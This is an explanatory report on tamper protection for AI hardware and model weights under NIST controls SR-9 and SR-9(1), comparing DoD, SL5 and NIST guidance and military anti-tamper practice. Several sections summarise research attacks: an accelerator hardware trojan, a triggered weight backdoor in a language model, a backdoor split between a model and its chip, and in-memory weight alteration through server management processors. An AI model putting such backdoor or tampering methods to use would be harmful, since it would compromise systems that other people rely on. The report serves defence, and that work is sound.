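# Tamper protection programmes for AI hardware and software across the development life cycle

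## What tampering is and which parts of an AI system it can reach

Tampering is the unauthorised alteration, substitution or reverse engineering of hardware, software or files. Makers of bank cards, cash machines and cipher equipment have protected their products against it for decades. The new targets in AI systems are accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the computation, and the files of weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. A tamper protection programme is the set of plans, roles, technologies and checks an organisation uses to try to prevent, detect and respond to tampering. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of security measures maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires such a programme in control SR-9.

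*Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack at the design stage, before a chip is manufactured and delivered. The researchers added a hardware trojan, a malicious change to the circuit, to a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx. The circuit grew by 0.24% and ran no slower. The trojan stays dormant until someone with access to the finished device loads it with replacement values. From then on, it swaps 30 parameters of a traffic-sign model as they stream into the accelerator, without changing the model file. The model then classifies a stop sign carrying a particular pattern as a right-of-way sign.

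In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered the weights of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model that anyone can download, after its training had finished and without changing any hardware. They changed 0.019% of its parameters, all in a component that looks up stored values and feeds them into the model's computation. With a chosen trigger in the prompt, the altered model produced harmful answers to 47.8% of the requests in one standard test set and 64.0% in another. Without the trigger, the rates were 0.9% and zero.

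Comparing the weights file with the developer's original exposes the second attack but not the first, because the chip makes its substitutions after the file has passed every check. Finding the trojan requires examining the circuit, which Warnecke and colleagues consider possible only through difficult reverse engineering. The chip attacker needs access to both the design and the device in use, which the researchers consider within reach of nation-states and multinational corporations. They demonstrated the attack on a tiny model; the published figures imply about 43,000 parameters. The weights attacker only needs a victim who loads a modified file without checking it. Fogel and colleagues assume such a victim, but also supply a verifier that detects the change before loading.

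### Reverse engineering, modification and substitution

SR-9 names three threats, and they call for different defences.

Reverse engineering means studying or dismantling a product to learn how it works or to extract a secret from it, such as a chip's design, an encryption key or model weights that the developer has not released. It may leave the product undamaged, which makes it easy to overlook. It can also enable a more harmful attack. For example, the traffic-sign attacker has to extract the model from a working device before choosing which parameters to replace.

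Modification changes the item in place, as both experiments did. NIST's glossary covers only this case, defining *tampering* as an intentional but unauthorised act that modifies a system, its components, its intended behaviour or its data. An organisation that relied on this definition alone would leave copied designs and counterfeit parts out of scope, so SR-9's wider reading is more useful.

Substitution replaces the genuine item with another. For example, US prosecutors accuse three people linked to the server maker Super Micro of diverting servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China and filling a warehouse with thousands of empty dummies for inspectors to find. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes camera images of workers using hair dryers to move serial-number stickers from the real machines to the dummies.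 The alleged aim was to evade export controls, and no customer received a doctored server. But a buyer who checks a delivery only by its labels could be deceived in the same way, because labels can be moved from one machine to another.

### Resistance, evidence, detection and response

According to Smith's encyclopedia entry *Tamper Evidence* (2011), engineers who build protected devices treat "tamper-proof" as an aspiration and refer instead to four less ambitious properties.

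Tamper resistance, such as a bank vault, makes an attack slower, harder or more expensive. *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (Weingart, 2000), a survey by an IBM engineer, gives the thick steel case of a cash machine as another example, but notes that thieves had begun to drag whole machines away with chains and four-wheel-drive vehicles. Another weakness of resistance is that the owner may never learn of the loss if the intruder works neatly and puts everything back.

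Tamper evidence leaves a lasting sign for a later inspector. Examples include the foil seal under a medicine bottle's cap and a white paint, described by Weingart, that bleeds red when cut or scratched. Neither prevents tampering, and the evidence is worthless unless people carry out scheduled inspections.

Tamper detection senses an attack while it is happening, like the contact switch on an alarmed window. Tamper response is the action that follows, such as a siren in a house or, in an unattended device, zeroisation, which erases keys so that nobody can recover them. Weingart's 2000 survey treats detection and response as a single burglar-alarm approach, but his 1999 slides in *Physical Security Attacks & Defenses* list them separately, with membranes and sensors under detection and zeroisation under response. The distinction is useful because a sensor can work while the action it should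 trigger fails. Some early bank security modules almost combined the two in one part. Ross Anderson's chapter *Tamper Resistance* describes how their makers wired the power supply of the key memory through switches on the lid, so that opening the enclosure erased the keys.

All four properties have counterparts in software. Encrypting a stored model provides resistance because it makes the model harder to read or usefully alter. A digital signature that no longer matches the file is evidence of tampering. Checking the signature each time the model loads is detection, and refusing to start when the check fails is a response.

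Machine-learning researchers also use "tamper-resistant" to describe open-weight models trained to withstand harmful fine-tuning, which is further training that removes a model's safeguards. That is a different problem because the person changing the model already has the file and controls the machine it runs on.

### The parts, from the chip up

Each layer of an AI system depends on the layers below it. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that New Zealand's cyber security centre issued jointly with agencies in seven other countries, divides the supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Tamper protection needs a finer division, because a chip, the board it sits on and the firmware inside it usually come from different suppliers. The table shows the usual arrangement for a developer that buys its accelerators.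 Its three columns group the eight life-cycle stages that NIST lists.

| Part | Research, design and manufacture | Acquisition, delivery and integration | Operation, maintenance and disposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip: the accelerator itself | Chip designer, suppliers of licensed design blocks, foundry, packaging and test firms | Server maker, distributors, freight carriers | Data-centre operator, repair firms, recyclers |
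| Board: the circuit board and server around the chip | Server maker and its contract manufacturers | Resellers, freight carriers, installers | Data-centre technicians, repair firms, recyclers |
| Firmware: low-level code stored in the chip or board | Chip designer, server maker, outside firmware suppliers | Server maker's factory, then the operator's installers | Vendors who issue updates, operator staff who apply them and wipe devices |
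| Driver: software that lets the operating system use the chip | Chip designer, operating-system developers | Operator's or cloud provider's platform team | The same platform team |
| Training code | AI developer's engineers, open-source maintainers | Developer's infrastructure team | Research engineers, repository administrators |
| Data | Website authors, data vendors, labelling contractors | Developer's data team | Storage administrators, data team |
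| Checkpoints: snapshots of the weights saved during training | Training team | Fine-tuning and evaluation teams | Storage administrators |
| Released weights | Developer's release team | Model-sharing site or cloud host, deploying company | Deploying company, and for open weights anyone with a copy |

Most of the danger lies in the hand-offs between companies, which send each other a chip's design files before it is made and often buy finished blocks from specialist vendors. The designer, a block vendor, the manufacturer or someone who intercepts the files could insert a trojan, and Warnecke and colleagues point out that one rogue party is often enough.

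The model's files change hands almost as often, though mostly inside one company. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, notes that different teams usually handle initial training, fine-tuning and deployment, with separate storage in between. If permissions on that storage are badly set, a malicious insider could alter the weights, and every application built on them would inherit the change. Earlier in the supply chain, a compromised software package could modify training data unnoticed. An attacker can also poison data before the developer collects it, by planting material on web pages that a crawler will later fetch.

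Model weights are rarely released on their own. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities (2026)* lists the adapters (small add-on weight files), tokenizers (which cut text into the units a model reads) and loading scripts that come with them. A malicious adapter can change a model's behaviour while the base weights stay identical, and some model packages contain code that runs as soon as a user loads them. A protection plan therefore has to cover the whole package.

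The middle of the stack gets less attention than either end, but an October 2026 demonstration suggests that it deserves more. Researchers at the security firm Eclypsium altered a model's weights in a running server's memory, without changing the chip or the stored weights file, so that a user who asked about chest pain was told to stay at home. According to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, they got in through auxiliary processors that help to run or remotely manage servers, and the change took less than a minute. The conditions were fairly demanding, since the attacker generally needs to be on a network that reaches those processors and certain security settings have to be off. Nvidia, whose platform the researchers used, replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block the route.

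An attacker can also split one attack across two layers. *HAMLOCK* (2025) describes a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, split between an image classifier and the chip. The attacker changes at most three neurons in the model so that they give unusually high values when the trigger appears. Two small circuits on the chip detect those values and force the wrong answer. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) reports that the simplest version misclassified every triggered image on the malicious chip, while the altered model on its own did so less than 1% of the time. Two standard tools for detecting backdoored models found nothing. Comparing the model with a trusted original would still reveal the changed weights, but a buyer who can only test the model's behaviour would see nothing wrong. A company that assigns chips to one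 team and models to another, with nobody responsible for the combination, would struggle to find this kind of attack.

### Hashes, signatures, roots of trust, attestation and TEEs

Five technical ideas recur in almost every defence against tampering with code or models.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for SHA-256, a common choice. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single bit produces an unrelated one. Constructing a different file to match a given hash would take on the order of 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make. A team that recorded a checkpoint's hash in March can therefore recompute it in June to check whether the file has changed. However, an intruder who can replace the file may also be able to replace the recorded hash.

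A digital signature fixes that weakness. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Signing combines the private key with the file's hash, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the signature belongs to that exact file. Nobody can forge a signature without the private key. A developer whose model fills many files can list all their hashes in a manifest and sign the list once. The list has to be complete because the *BadEngram* attack leaves the conventional weights untouched, so a check restricted to those weights would pass. A file with a valid signature can still be unsafe. NCSC-NZ cautions that hashes and signatures on data verify it only against the source, and do not cover changes someone made before publication.

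Some program has to carry out these checks, and an attacker who replaces that program can make every check pass. A second program that checks the first could be replaced too. The checks therefore have to start from a root of trust, a small hardware component that the rest of the system trusts without further proof. It typically holds keys and a little code that the manufacturer has made very hard to change. When the machine starts, the root checks the first piece of firmware, which checks the next piece, and so on. Many laptops and servers have a root of trust called a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM.

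Attestation extends this to a distant observer. The observer sends the device a fresh random number. The device signs that number together with the hashes of its loaded software, using a key that only it holds. The observer then checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hashes with the expected ones. The random number prevents the device from replaying an old, valid answer. Attestation covers a device's identity and software but not its circuits, so a chip with a hardware trojan could pass. The word has a second meaning in AI governance. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses it for assurances about a model's properties, such as its performance or fairness.

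A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. In the design RAND outlines, an encryption engine scrambles data on its way into memory and unscrambles it only for computation, so an intruder who controls the operating system still cannot read it. TEEs and attestation usually go together, because a customer who sends secret weights to a rented server wants proof that a genuine TEE will receive them.

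Today's accelerator TEEs defend against a hacked operating system or a prying cloud administrator, but much less against somebody who can open the server. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI laboratories against the most capable states, notes that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. It asks for tamper protection around the compute cores and accelerator memory, where data sits unencrypted during computation. RAND also passes on one vendor's description of such enclaves as tamper-proof against physical access, which is too generous for AI accelerators.

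## What SR-9 and SR-9(1) require, and how AI security documents apply them

SR-9 is one sentence: "Implement a tamper protection program for the system, system component, or system service." Its enhancement, SR-9(1), adds another: "Employ anti-tamper technologies, tools, and techniques throughout the system development life cycle." In NIST's catalogue, an enhancement is an addition that strengthens a base control. A short discussion follows each sentence and explains it without adding requirements.

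SR-9 and SR-9(1) are broad enough to cover AI, though neither mentions it. NIST's glossary defines a system component as an identifiable building block of a system, whether hardware, software or firmware. An accelerator, a driver and a weights file all fit that definition.

SR-9 and SR-9(1) are also unusually open-ended. They set no minimum strength of protection and, unlike many controls in the catalogue, have no blanks for the organisation to fill in. SR-10, which covers inspection, has blanks for which components to inspect and how often. Under SR-9, a company could claim to have a programme whether it put numbered stickers on its server cases and wrote a two-page plan or wrapped every accelerator in a sensor mesh wired to erase its keys. The control's wording gives an assessor little basis for telling the two apart, so almost everything depends on the detail added by the organisation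 or a more specific document.

The one piece of design advice in the discussion of SR-9 is to combine tamper resistance or detection with strong identification, both during distribution and in use. An unbroken seal shows that nobody has opened a box, but not that it is the box the buyer ordered. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case had genuine serial-number stickers, and seals would only have made them more convincing.

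### Eight stages and three techniques

NIST's discussion of SR-9(1) lists eight stages: research and development, design, manufacturing, acquisition, delivery, integration, operations and maintenance, and disposal. These stages apply directly to a chip but need some interpretation for a model. One workable reading is to treat training as manufacturing, downloading someone else's base model as acquisition, and deleting old checkpoints as disposal.

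The translation matters because an AI developer controls different stages for each kind of asset. It carries out most of the stages for its own models, but it usually has no part in the stages before acquisition for accelerators it buys. For those stages, it can meet the "throughout" requirement only by getting its suppliers to do the work. Another control, SR-5, covers the tools for this, and NIST's examples include trusted or controlled distribution, purchases that hide the end user or the equipment's purpose, and contracts that require tamper-evident packaging.

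NIST also names three techniques: obfuscation, self-checking and customisation.

Obfuscation means rewriting a program or circuit so that it works as before but is hard to understand. NIST claims only that obfuscation and self-checking make reverse engineering and modification harder, slower and more expensive. Obfuscation does little for model weights, because people already cannot read them and a thief can run a stolen copy without understanding it. Keeping weights secret therefore requires encryption and access control. Obfuscation is more useful for the code around a model and for chip designs, which an attacker must understand to alter selectively.

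In self-checking, a program or device tests its own integrity, for example by hashing its code as it runs. The test is no more reliable than the root of trust it depends on.

Customisation gives a system features that an off-the-shelf substitute would lack, such as an unusual board layout or a key that the manufacturer installs for one customer. A substitute then stands out sooner and does less damage. Companies that design their own accelerators can customise much more than companies that buy standard servers.

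All three are only examples. NIST asks for a combination of hardware and software techniques, and an organisation that adopted only these three could still have no way to prevent or detect someone opening a running server.

### From SA-18 to the High baseline

Revision 4 of the catalogue, from 2013, listed SR-9 and SR-9(1) as SA-18 and SA-18(1), in the family on acquiring systems and services. NIST moved them to a new family for supply-chain risk, with the prefix SR, when it published Revision 5 in September 2020. Cloudaware's *SA-18 Tamper Resistance and Detection*, a copy of the catalogue entry, marks the old control as withdrawn and moved to SR-9. A second enhancement, SA-18(2), covered inspection and became a separate control, SR-10.

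The older text of the life-cycle requirement, which STIG Viewer reproduces, required anti-tamper measures during "multiple phases" of the life cycle and named five: design, development, integration, operations and maintenance. The current text says "throughout", and its list of stages now includes manufacturing, acquisition, delivery and disposal. These are large additions for accelerators because they cover the factory, the freight carrier and the recycler. The title of SR-9(1) still says "Multiple Stages", which is probably left over from the earlier version. An organisation whose programme dates from before 2020 should check whether it covers only the original five stages.

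NIST assigns systems one of three impact levels based on the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. A system is Low if the effect would be limited, Moderate if it would be serious, and High if it would be severe or catastrophic. Each level has a baseline, a default set of controls that the organisation then adjusts. grokify's *SR*, an online listing of the supply-chain family, includes SR-9 and SR-9(1) only in the High baseline. Their predecessor, SA-18, was not in any baseline.

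Federal agencies have to start from these baselines. Private companies use them voluntarily unless a contract or customer requires them, and any organisation can add SR-9 to a Low or Moderate system if its own risk assessment supports it. In practice, the system's rating often determines whether an organisation adopts SR-9. If a company rates its model-hosting system as Moderate, perhaps because it treats weights as ordinary business information, its default controls will not include a tamper protection programme.

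### What the nearby controls would catch

Four other controls overlap with SR-9, and an organisation that has implemented them might reasonably think that it already has a tamper protection programme.

SR-4 requires a record of provenance, meaning where a component or data set came from and who has handled it. The record would expose an accelerator that arrived through an unknown reseller, or an adapter file that nobody can trace to its author. An enhancement, SR-4(3), also requires the organisation to validate that what it received is genuine and unaltered. Suggested methods include hashes, signatures and monitoring for performance outside the specification. But an accurate provenance record can still fail to reveal tampering. In the traffic-sign attack by Warnecke and colleagues, the record could correctly name every company that handled the chip, including the one that inserted the trojan.

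SR-11 deals with counterfeits, and would catch an old chip relabelled as a newer model or an empty case passed off as a server. An enhancement covers equipment awaiting repair or returning from it, when a swap is easy. SR-11 would miss the trojan too, because the altered chip comes from the right manufacturer and has the right part number.

SR-10 requires inspections for tampering at random, on a schedule, or when there is cause for suspicion. NIST's examples of cause include changes in a part's packaging, specification, factory or seller, and staff returning from high-risk locations. The control is aimed at equipment that has left the organisation's premises. An inspection would catch a board that comes back from a repair shop with an extra component, but would miss tampering that was done and concealed between inspections or that is too small for the inspector's methods to reveal.

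SI-7 requires tools that detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information. These tools, if given a hash from a trustworthy copy, would catch the altered language model that Fogel and colleagues built. They cannot detect a change in a circuit, or a change made to a file before the organisation recorded its hash.

An attacker could open a running server, read the weights out of memory and close the case without changing the server's provenance, the authenticity of its parts or the hashes of its files. An inspector might notice something, but only if somebody had already fitted a seal or sensor to check. SR-9 is the control that covers fitting them. It is also the only one of the five controls that aims to make attacks harder, and the only one whose discussion covers reverse engineering, which may leave no change to find.

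SR-10 and SR-11 are in all three baselines, SI-7 is in Moderate and High, and SR-4 is in none. An organisation at the Moderate level therefore has to inspect equipment for tampering, but does not have to fit anything that would make tampering visible.

### Additions from FedRAMP and SP 800-161

Two US government documents add some detail to SR-9 without mentioning AI.

FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, includes SR-9 in its High baseline and adds a requirement. According to Cloudaware's *SR-9 Tamper Resistance and Detection (H)*, cloud providers must ensure that their vendors supply authentic software and patches, and that the safeguards are documented. For an AI cloud, this would naturally extend to accelerator drivers and server management software. A sensible way to comply would be to require a vendor signature on each patch, write a procedure for checking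 it and record the checks.

The addition is narrower than the control it belongs to. It concerns software and is closer to SR-11 and SI-7 than to anti-tamper engineering. A provider could meet it by verifying every patch, without doing anything about the physical security of its accelerators. The base sentence of SR-9 would still apply to that provider, but evidence for the addition is much easier to produce, so a hurried team is likely to focus on that.

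SP 800-161 Revision 1, NIST's guide to managing supply-chain risk, advises enterprises to apply tamper resistance and detection to critical components at a minimum. It recommends identifying those components through a criticality analysis, a structured assessment of which parts the mission depends on. This keeps the work manageable, since no organisation can protect every cable and fan to the same standard. However, any mistake in the analysis carries over to the programme. For example, if the analysis covers accelerators but omits the small processors that manage the servers, the programme will omit them too.

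### How three AI security documents apply the controls

SR-9 is so open that AI organisations need something more specific, and three documents from 2025 and 2026 go some way towards providing it.

In July 2025, the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2025) issued version 2 of its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, which helps owners of military AI systems choose controls for each phase of a system's life. The SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, is an overlay, a document that adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest level in RAND's scheme for protecting model weights. In January 2026, NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, which learns from past data to forecast or classify.

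| | DoD, tailoring guide | Thiergart and colleagues, SL5 standard | NIST, predictive AI outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Version 2, July 2025; guidance from which system owners choose | Version 0.1, March 2026; voluntary preliminary draft | Discussion draft, January 2026; list of controls incomplete |
| Systems covered | Any AI system that DoD uses or operates | Frontier AI laboratories' most sensitive models and the facilities that hold them | Organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI |
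| Starting point | CNSSI 1253, the control set for national security systems | SP 800-53, with most controls from existing high-security baselines also necessary | Moderate baseline |
| SR-9 | AI models only, in the design-and-develop table only | Accelerators in Weight Enclaves | Not proposed |
| SR-9(1) | Not listed | Chip providers | Not proposed |
| SR-4 | AI models, with SR-4(3) | Not listed | Proposed |
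| SR-10 | Not listed | Critical hardware, before first use and periodically | Not proposed, but already in the baseline |
| SR-11 | Not listed | Lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers | Proposed |
| SI-7 | Models and infrastructure, during development | Includes SI-7(15): only signed code runs on Weight Enclave accelerators | Proposed, with an automated response to violations |

#### The DoD guide: models, early on

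DoD divides an AI system into the model and the infrastructure layer, which is the hosting environment that provides computing power, storage and networks. The design-and-develop table lists 15 controls and enhancements, with a column for each part. SR-9 has a cross only in the models column.

That is surprising, because the threat that introduces the same group of tables includes compromised hardware as well as data, software and models. The guide's history may partly explain it. The main change in version 2 was a set of controls for assessing AI models, so SR-9 probably came in with them. DoD also has older rules for hardware, and the guide refers owners of militarily important systems to the department's separate anti-tamper directive.

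The blank does not exempt military servers from tamper protection, because DoD systems must still meet the controls that CNSSI 1253 assigns to them. The guide also describes its tables as a starting point, not a complete analysis. But a team that used them as a checklist would assign SR-9 to its data scientists rather than to the people who run the machines.

Another limitation is that DoD's table of controls for systems in use contains neither SR-9 nor SI-7, even though its list of threats to those systems includes physical access to the environment and full access to the model. A team that followed the tables literally would have an explicit integrity check on the model during development but not after deployment. The omission is hard to justify because weights are exposed for much longer in service than in development. The easy remedy is to include both controls in the deployment plan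 as well.

#### The SL5 standard: accelerators and their makers

Thiergart and colleagues apply SR-9 to accelerators in Weight Enclaves, the isolated parts of a laboratory's network where systems have direct access to the most sensitive weights. Protection must extend beyond the root of trust to every place where confidential data is unencrypted. This is the most specific reading of SR-9 in the three documents, but each organisation still chooses its mechanisms based on its threat model and risk assessment, with zeroisation as one possible response.

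For many supply-chain controls, the standard simply refers the reader to SP 800-161, but for SR-9 and SR-9(1), Thiergart and colleagues wrote their own guidance. Advice to protect critical components is of little use to a laboratory that already knows its accelerators are critical and wants to know which parts of them to protect.

SR-9(1) applies to chip providers, who must use anti-tamper technologies throughout development, including design, manufacturing and integration. The stated reason is that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacture can bypass every other security mechanism. A laboratory that adopts the standard cannot carry out this requirement itself and has to persuade a supplier to do so. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop, so the laboratory has to approach the supplier while the supplier is still planning the chip. A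 small laboratory that buys a few thousand accelerators may have little influence over that plan.

The guidance on SR-9 does not cover model files or the accelerators that researchers use for experiments outside Weight Enclaves. This is partly because the first draft concentrates on measures that need years of preparation, such as redesigning a chip, rather than those that can be left until later, such as signing a checkpoint. Thiergart and colleagues also state that SL5 will need most controls from existing high-security baselines, and they plan to map FedRAMP High, which contains SR-9, in a later version. An online copy that the SL5 Task Force (2026) updated on 4 June is still version 0.1, so that mapping is yet to come.

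#### The NIST outline: parts of a programme without the programme

NIST's outline proposes nearly 60 controls and enhancements, including SR-4 (provenance), SR-11 (authenticity) and SI-7 (integrity), but not SR-9 or SR-9(1).

Two choices help explain the absence. The outline assumes that the organisation has implemented the Moderate baseline, which does not contain SR-9. NIST then starts from its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and selects further controls that counter them. That taxonomy mainly covers attacks on data and models, such as poisoned training data and inputs crafted to cause errors, so this method is unlikely to lead to seals and sensors.

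The outline's two examples are a system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance and one that screens job applicants. Few intelligence services would open a server to steal a model that screens CVs, so leaving SR-9 out of the defaults for such a system is defensible. The outline is not intended for frontier laboratories and would be a poor template for them. Its life cycle covers only training, deployment and maintenance, so it leaves out the manufacture, delivery and disposal of chips.

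NIST describes the list as incomplete and says it will revisit the Moderate assumption in light of comments. It planned to publish a full draft by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, a quarter that ended in June. As of 20 October 2026, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still lists the January outline as the latest text. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS following an executive order that tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Documents issued under the old name remain unchanged.

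SR-9 would fit better in a later volume. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a planned overlay for AI developers, which would link the catalogue to the model artefacts that NIST's secure-development guidance already identifies as critical for security. If NIST applies SR-9 to weights and checkpoints, it will probably do so in that overlay. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027, if resources allow.

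### What falls between the documents

None of the three documents applies both controls to both computing hardware and model artefacts. DoD applies SR-9 to models but omits SR-9(1). Thiergart and colleagues apply both controls to accelerators and their makers. NIST's outline contains neither control. The wording of SR-9 covers both chips and files, so the gap is in the guidance, which most teams work from.

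The three documents give no SR-9 guidance for parts of an AI system that are neither models nor accelerators, such as circuit boards, drivers and the auxiliary processors that manage servers. Eclypsium's researchers used these auxiliary processors to change a model's weights in memory. Other controls apply to some of these parts, such as SI-7 for firmware, but the three documents contain no instruction to include the parts in a tamper protection programme.

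NIST's other recent publications describe the danger but do not close the gap. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), describes a concentrated and poorly secured hardware supply chain in which states may plant backdoors in servers, accelerators and networking equipment. It ranks attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centres. But the draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the supply chain, the building and the staff to a separate initiative. The security overlay for high-performance computing by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), which also covers machines that train AI models, starts from the Moderate baseline, as the predictive AI outline does.

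For now, an organisation that wants a complete programme has to assemble it itself. The most practical method is to draw a grid with the eight stages from SR-9(1) as columns and the organisation's own list of parts, from chips to released weights, as rows. The SL5 guidance fills in the cells for accelerators. DoD's entry justifies a row for models but gives no measures for it, so those have to come from SR-4, SI-7, encryption and access control. Each remaining cell needs a named owner or a written reason for leaving it empty. One person also needs authority over both the chip and model rows, because attacks such as HAMLOCK are split between the two.

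## Deciding what to protect, from whom and how strongly

A grid of parts and stages shows where protection could go, but not how much each cell deserves. That takes a written plan. A workable one settles six matters, in this order because each depends on the ones before it:

1. List the assets, meaning everything an attacker could alter, replace or copy. The list should cover the whole model package and the processors that manage each server.
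2. Rank each asset twice, by the harm its alteration would cause and by the harm its theft would cause.
3. Name the attacker, with an estimate of their skill, money, time and access.
4. Choose a strength of protection: how long the asset should hold out against that attacker, and whether the aim is to prevent an attack, interrupt it or reveal it afterwards.
5. Assign an owner who has the budget for the work and the authority to refuse a delivery or take a server out of service.
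6. Fix the response. Staff who find a broken seal or a hash that does not match need to know whom to alert, what to shut down and which keys to erase.

Ranking assets by the harm from theft often gives a different order from ranking them by the harm from tampering. Nobody gains by stealing a model that anyone can download, but an altered copy could harm everyone who runs it. The firmware on a management processor has little value to a thief, yet Eclypsium's researchers used such processors to reach a model's weights. Someone who steals a signing key can pass off altered files as genuine, so the key should rank at least as high as the most important file it signs.

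The plan has to include the response to suspected tampering because the decision is hard to make on the spot. Without instructions, a technician who finds a broken seal on a running server must choose between halting an expensive training run and continuing on hardware that may have been compromised.

### How the US military decides

The US military has made similar decisions about weapons since 1999, when the Department of Defense told each service to use anti-tamper techniques. It was concerned that an adversary could take apart a weapon that had been exported, stolen or lost in battle.

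The department's term for what it protects is critical program information, although the term covers hardware too. The Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015), an instruction to all its branches, defines it as elements of US capability that give the country's forces a technical advantage and whose compromise would undermine its military pre-eminence. Algorithms and specific components can both qualify, whether they are in the weapon itself or in its training and maintenance equipment. Staff have to identify these elements early and reassess them throughout development. They must also include elements that their project inherits from another one. Three factors then determine the protection:

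- Consequence is the damage to US military advantage if an element is compromised, and the time and resources needed to regain that advantage.
- Exposure is the likelihood that an adversary will obtain the finished item, which depends mainly on where it operates.
- Threat is the interest and skill of foreign adversaries in obtaining the element.

All three also apply to AI. The consequences of weight theft last until the model is no longer worth having, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Weights are more exposed in a rented data centre than in the developer's own guarded building, and most exposed of the three in a server on a customer's premises.

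The military model concentrates on theft and reverse engineering. Its definition of anti-tamper covers alteration only when it results from reverse engineering, and a separate instruction covers the functions a mission depends on. An AI developer adapting the model has to rank the risk of alteration as well.

The other change concerns purchased equipment. The Defense Acquisition University's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment* excludes unmodified commercial products from critical program information. That is reasonable if the product's design is the only secret, because an adversary can buy the same product. A standard accelerator may contain none of the laboratory's secrets when it arrives, but it holds the laboratory's model weights once it is in use.

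#### The plan and its reviewers

The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), the directive that governs the protection itself, describes what an anti-tamper plan contains:

- the critical elements, how critical each one is and the level of protection it needs
- the overall concept for protecting them
- the chosen techniques and how engineers will implement them
- a plan for evaluating the result
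- a plan for managing cryptographic keys.

The plan can start as an outline and gain detail as the project matures. It is an appendix to a broader protection plan, which also covers the mission's critical functions. The directive separately requires each branch of the department to set up an office responsible for anti-tamper budgets and management. The directive gives little guidance on how a project should respond to tampering, so an AI developer has to add that part.

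The engineers who write the plan do not approve it. The Air Force, which leads anti-tamper work for the whole department, assesses each plan. It then gives written advice on the plan's adequacy to the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a project may enter its next phase. Evaluators independent of the project then test whether the protection meets its requirements, and the National Security Agency confirms that the cryptography is strong enough for those requirements. Before a protected system goes abroad, the Air Force confirms that it meets the anti-tamper requirements.

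An AI developer could hold similar reviews before decisions that are hard to reverse, such as ordering accelerators, approving a data-centre design or starting to train a model that needs stronger protection. Placing model weights on hardware that another company controls is the closest equivalent to an export.

Both documents remain in force in versions from late 2020. In August 2026, the directive was still on *DoW Issuances*, an official list that uses the department's new name, the Department of War. The instruction was still on the department's list of instructions in September.

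### What government auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, examined the programme twice. For its 2004 report, *Defense Acquisitions*, it collected information from 17 weapons projects and studied six in depth.

People disagreed about which technologies were critical. One manager listed 400, which an intelligence agency cut to about 50. Another treated a whole system as a single critical technology, and the agency divided it into about 15. In one case, two services used the same technology but only one protected it, so an adversary could have learned its secrets from the unprotected version. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it guarded model weights in the training cluster but let an evaluation team keep a copy on ordinary servers.

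Most of the projects GAO visited reported or expected higher costs. One estimated an increase of $31 million, or 10% of total unit cost, and another needed $56 million, also a 10% increase. On a third project, the contractor proposed $35 million of work, but the project office approved only part of it, for $12.5 million. The approved work contributed to a six-month delay. A fourth project expected to spend $87 million on two technologies, half of it on tests.

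Some of the trouble arose because projects adopted tamper protection late. One project had just received approval to start development when the 1999 policy appeared. Its officials thought it was too late to comply and obtained a waiver. In another project, a protective coating made the system malfunction. The coating team had not coordinated with the other engineers, so nobody discovered the problem until just before production.

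GAO concluded that anti-tamper protection generally becomes harder and more expensive the later a project adds it. It had limited evidence for this. The department had not collected cost data systematically, and the auditors did not compare similar projects that started early and late. They relied on officials' accounts, the difficulties of several projects that added protection late, and GAO's earlier work on other kinds of late requirements. The conclusion is still sound for accelerators, because customers cannot add memory encryption to a finished chip. The 10% figures are less useful because they come from two weapons projects more than 20 years ago.

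GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) found that many of the problems remained. Four of the five projects that had tried to choose a level of protection struggled to tell how much was enough. Some had received contradictory assessments of the threat, typically about how well foreign countries could reverse engineer US technology. The services also defined critical program information differently. The Army counted only state-of-the-art technologies, while the Navy counted software but put hardware in another category. Staff on one project thought that meeting several hundred information-security requirements would be enough, and had not consulted the department's anti-tamper reviewers. GAO responded that information security and anti-tamper protection overlap, but that meeting the requirements for one does not guarantee the other.

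The department fixed some of this. According to GAO's page for the 2004 audit, a July 2008 instruction established a database of critical information, training for staff and procedures for identifying critical items early. GAO closed two other recommendations as not implemented. The department had paid for a single study of how well anti-tamper techniques work instead of monitoring them continuously, and it never produced a business case showing whether the programme had enough staff and money.

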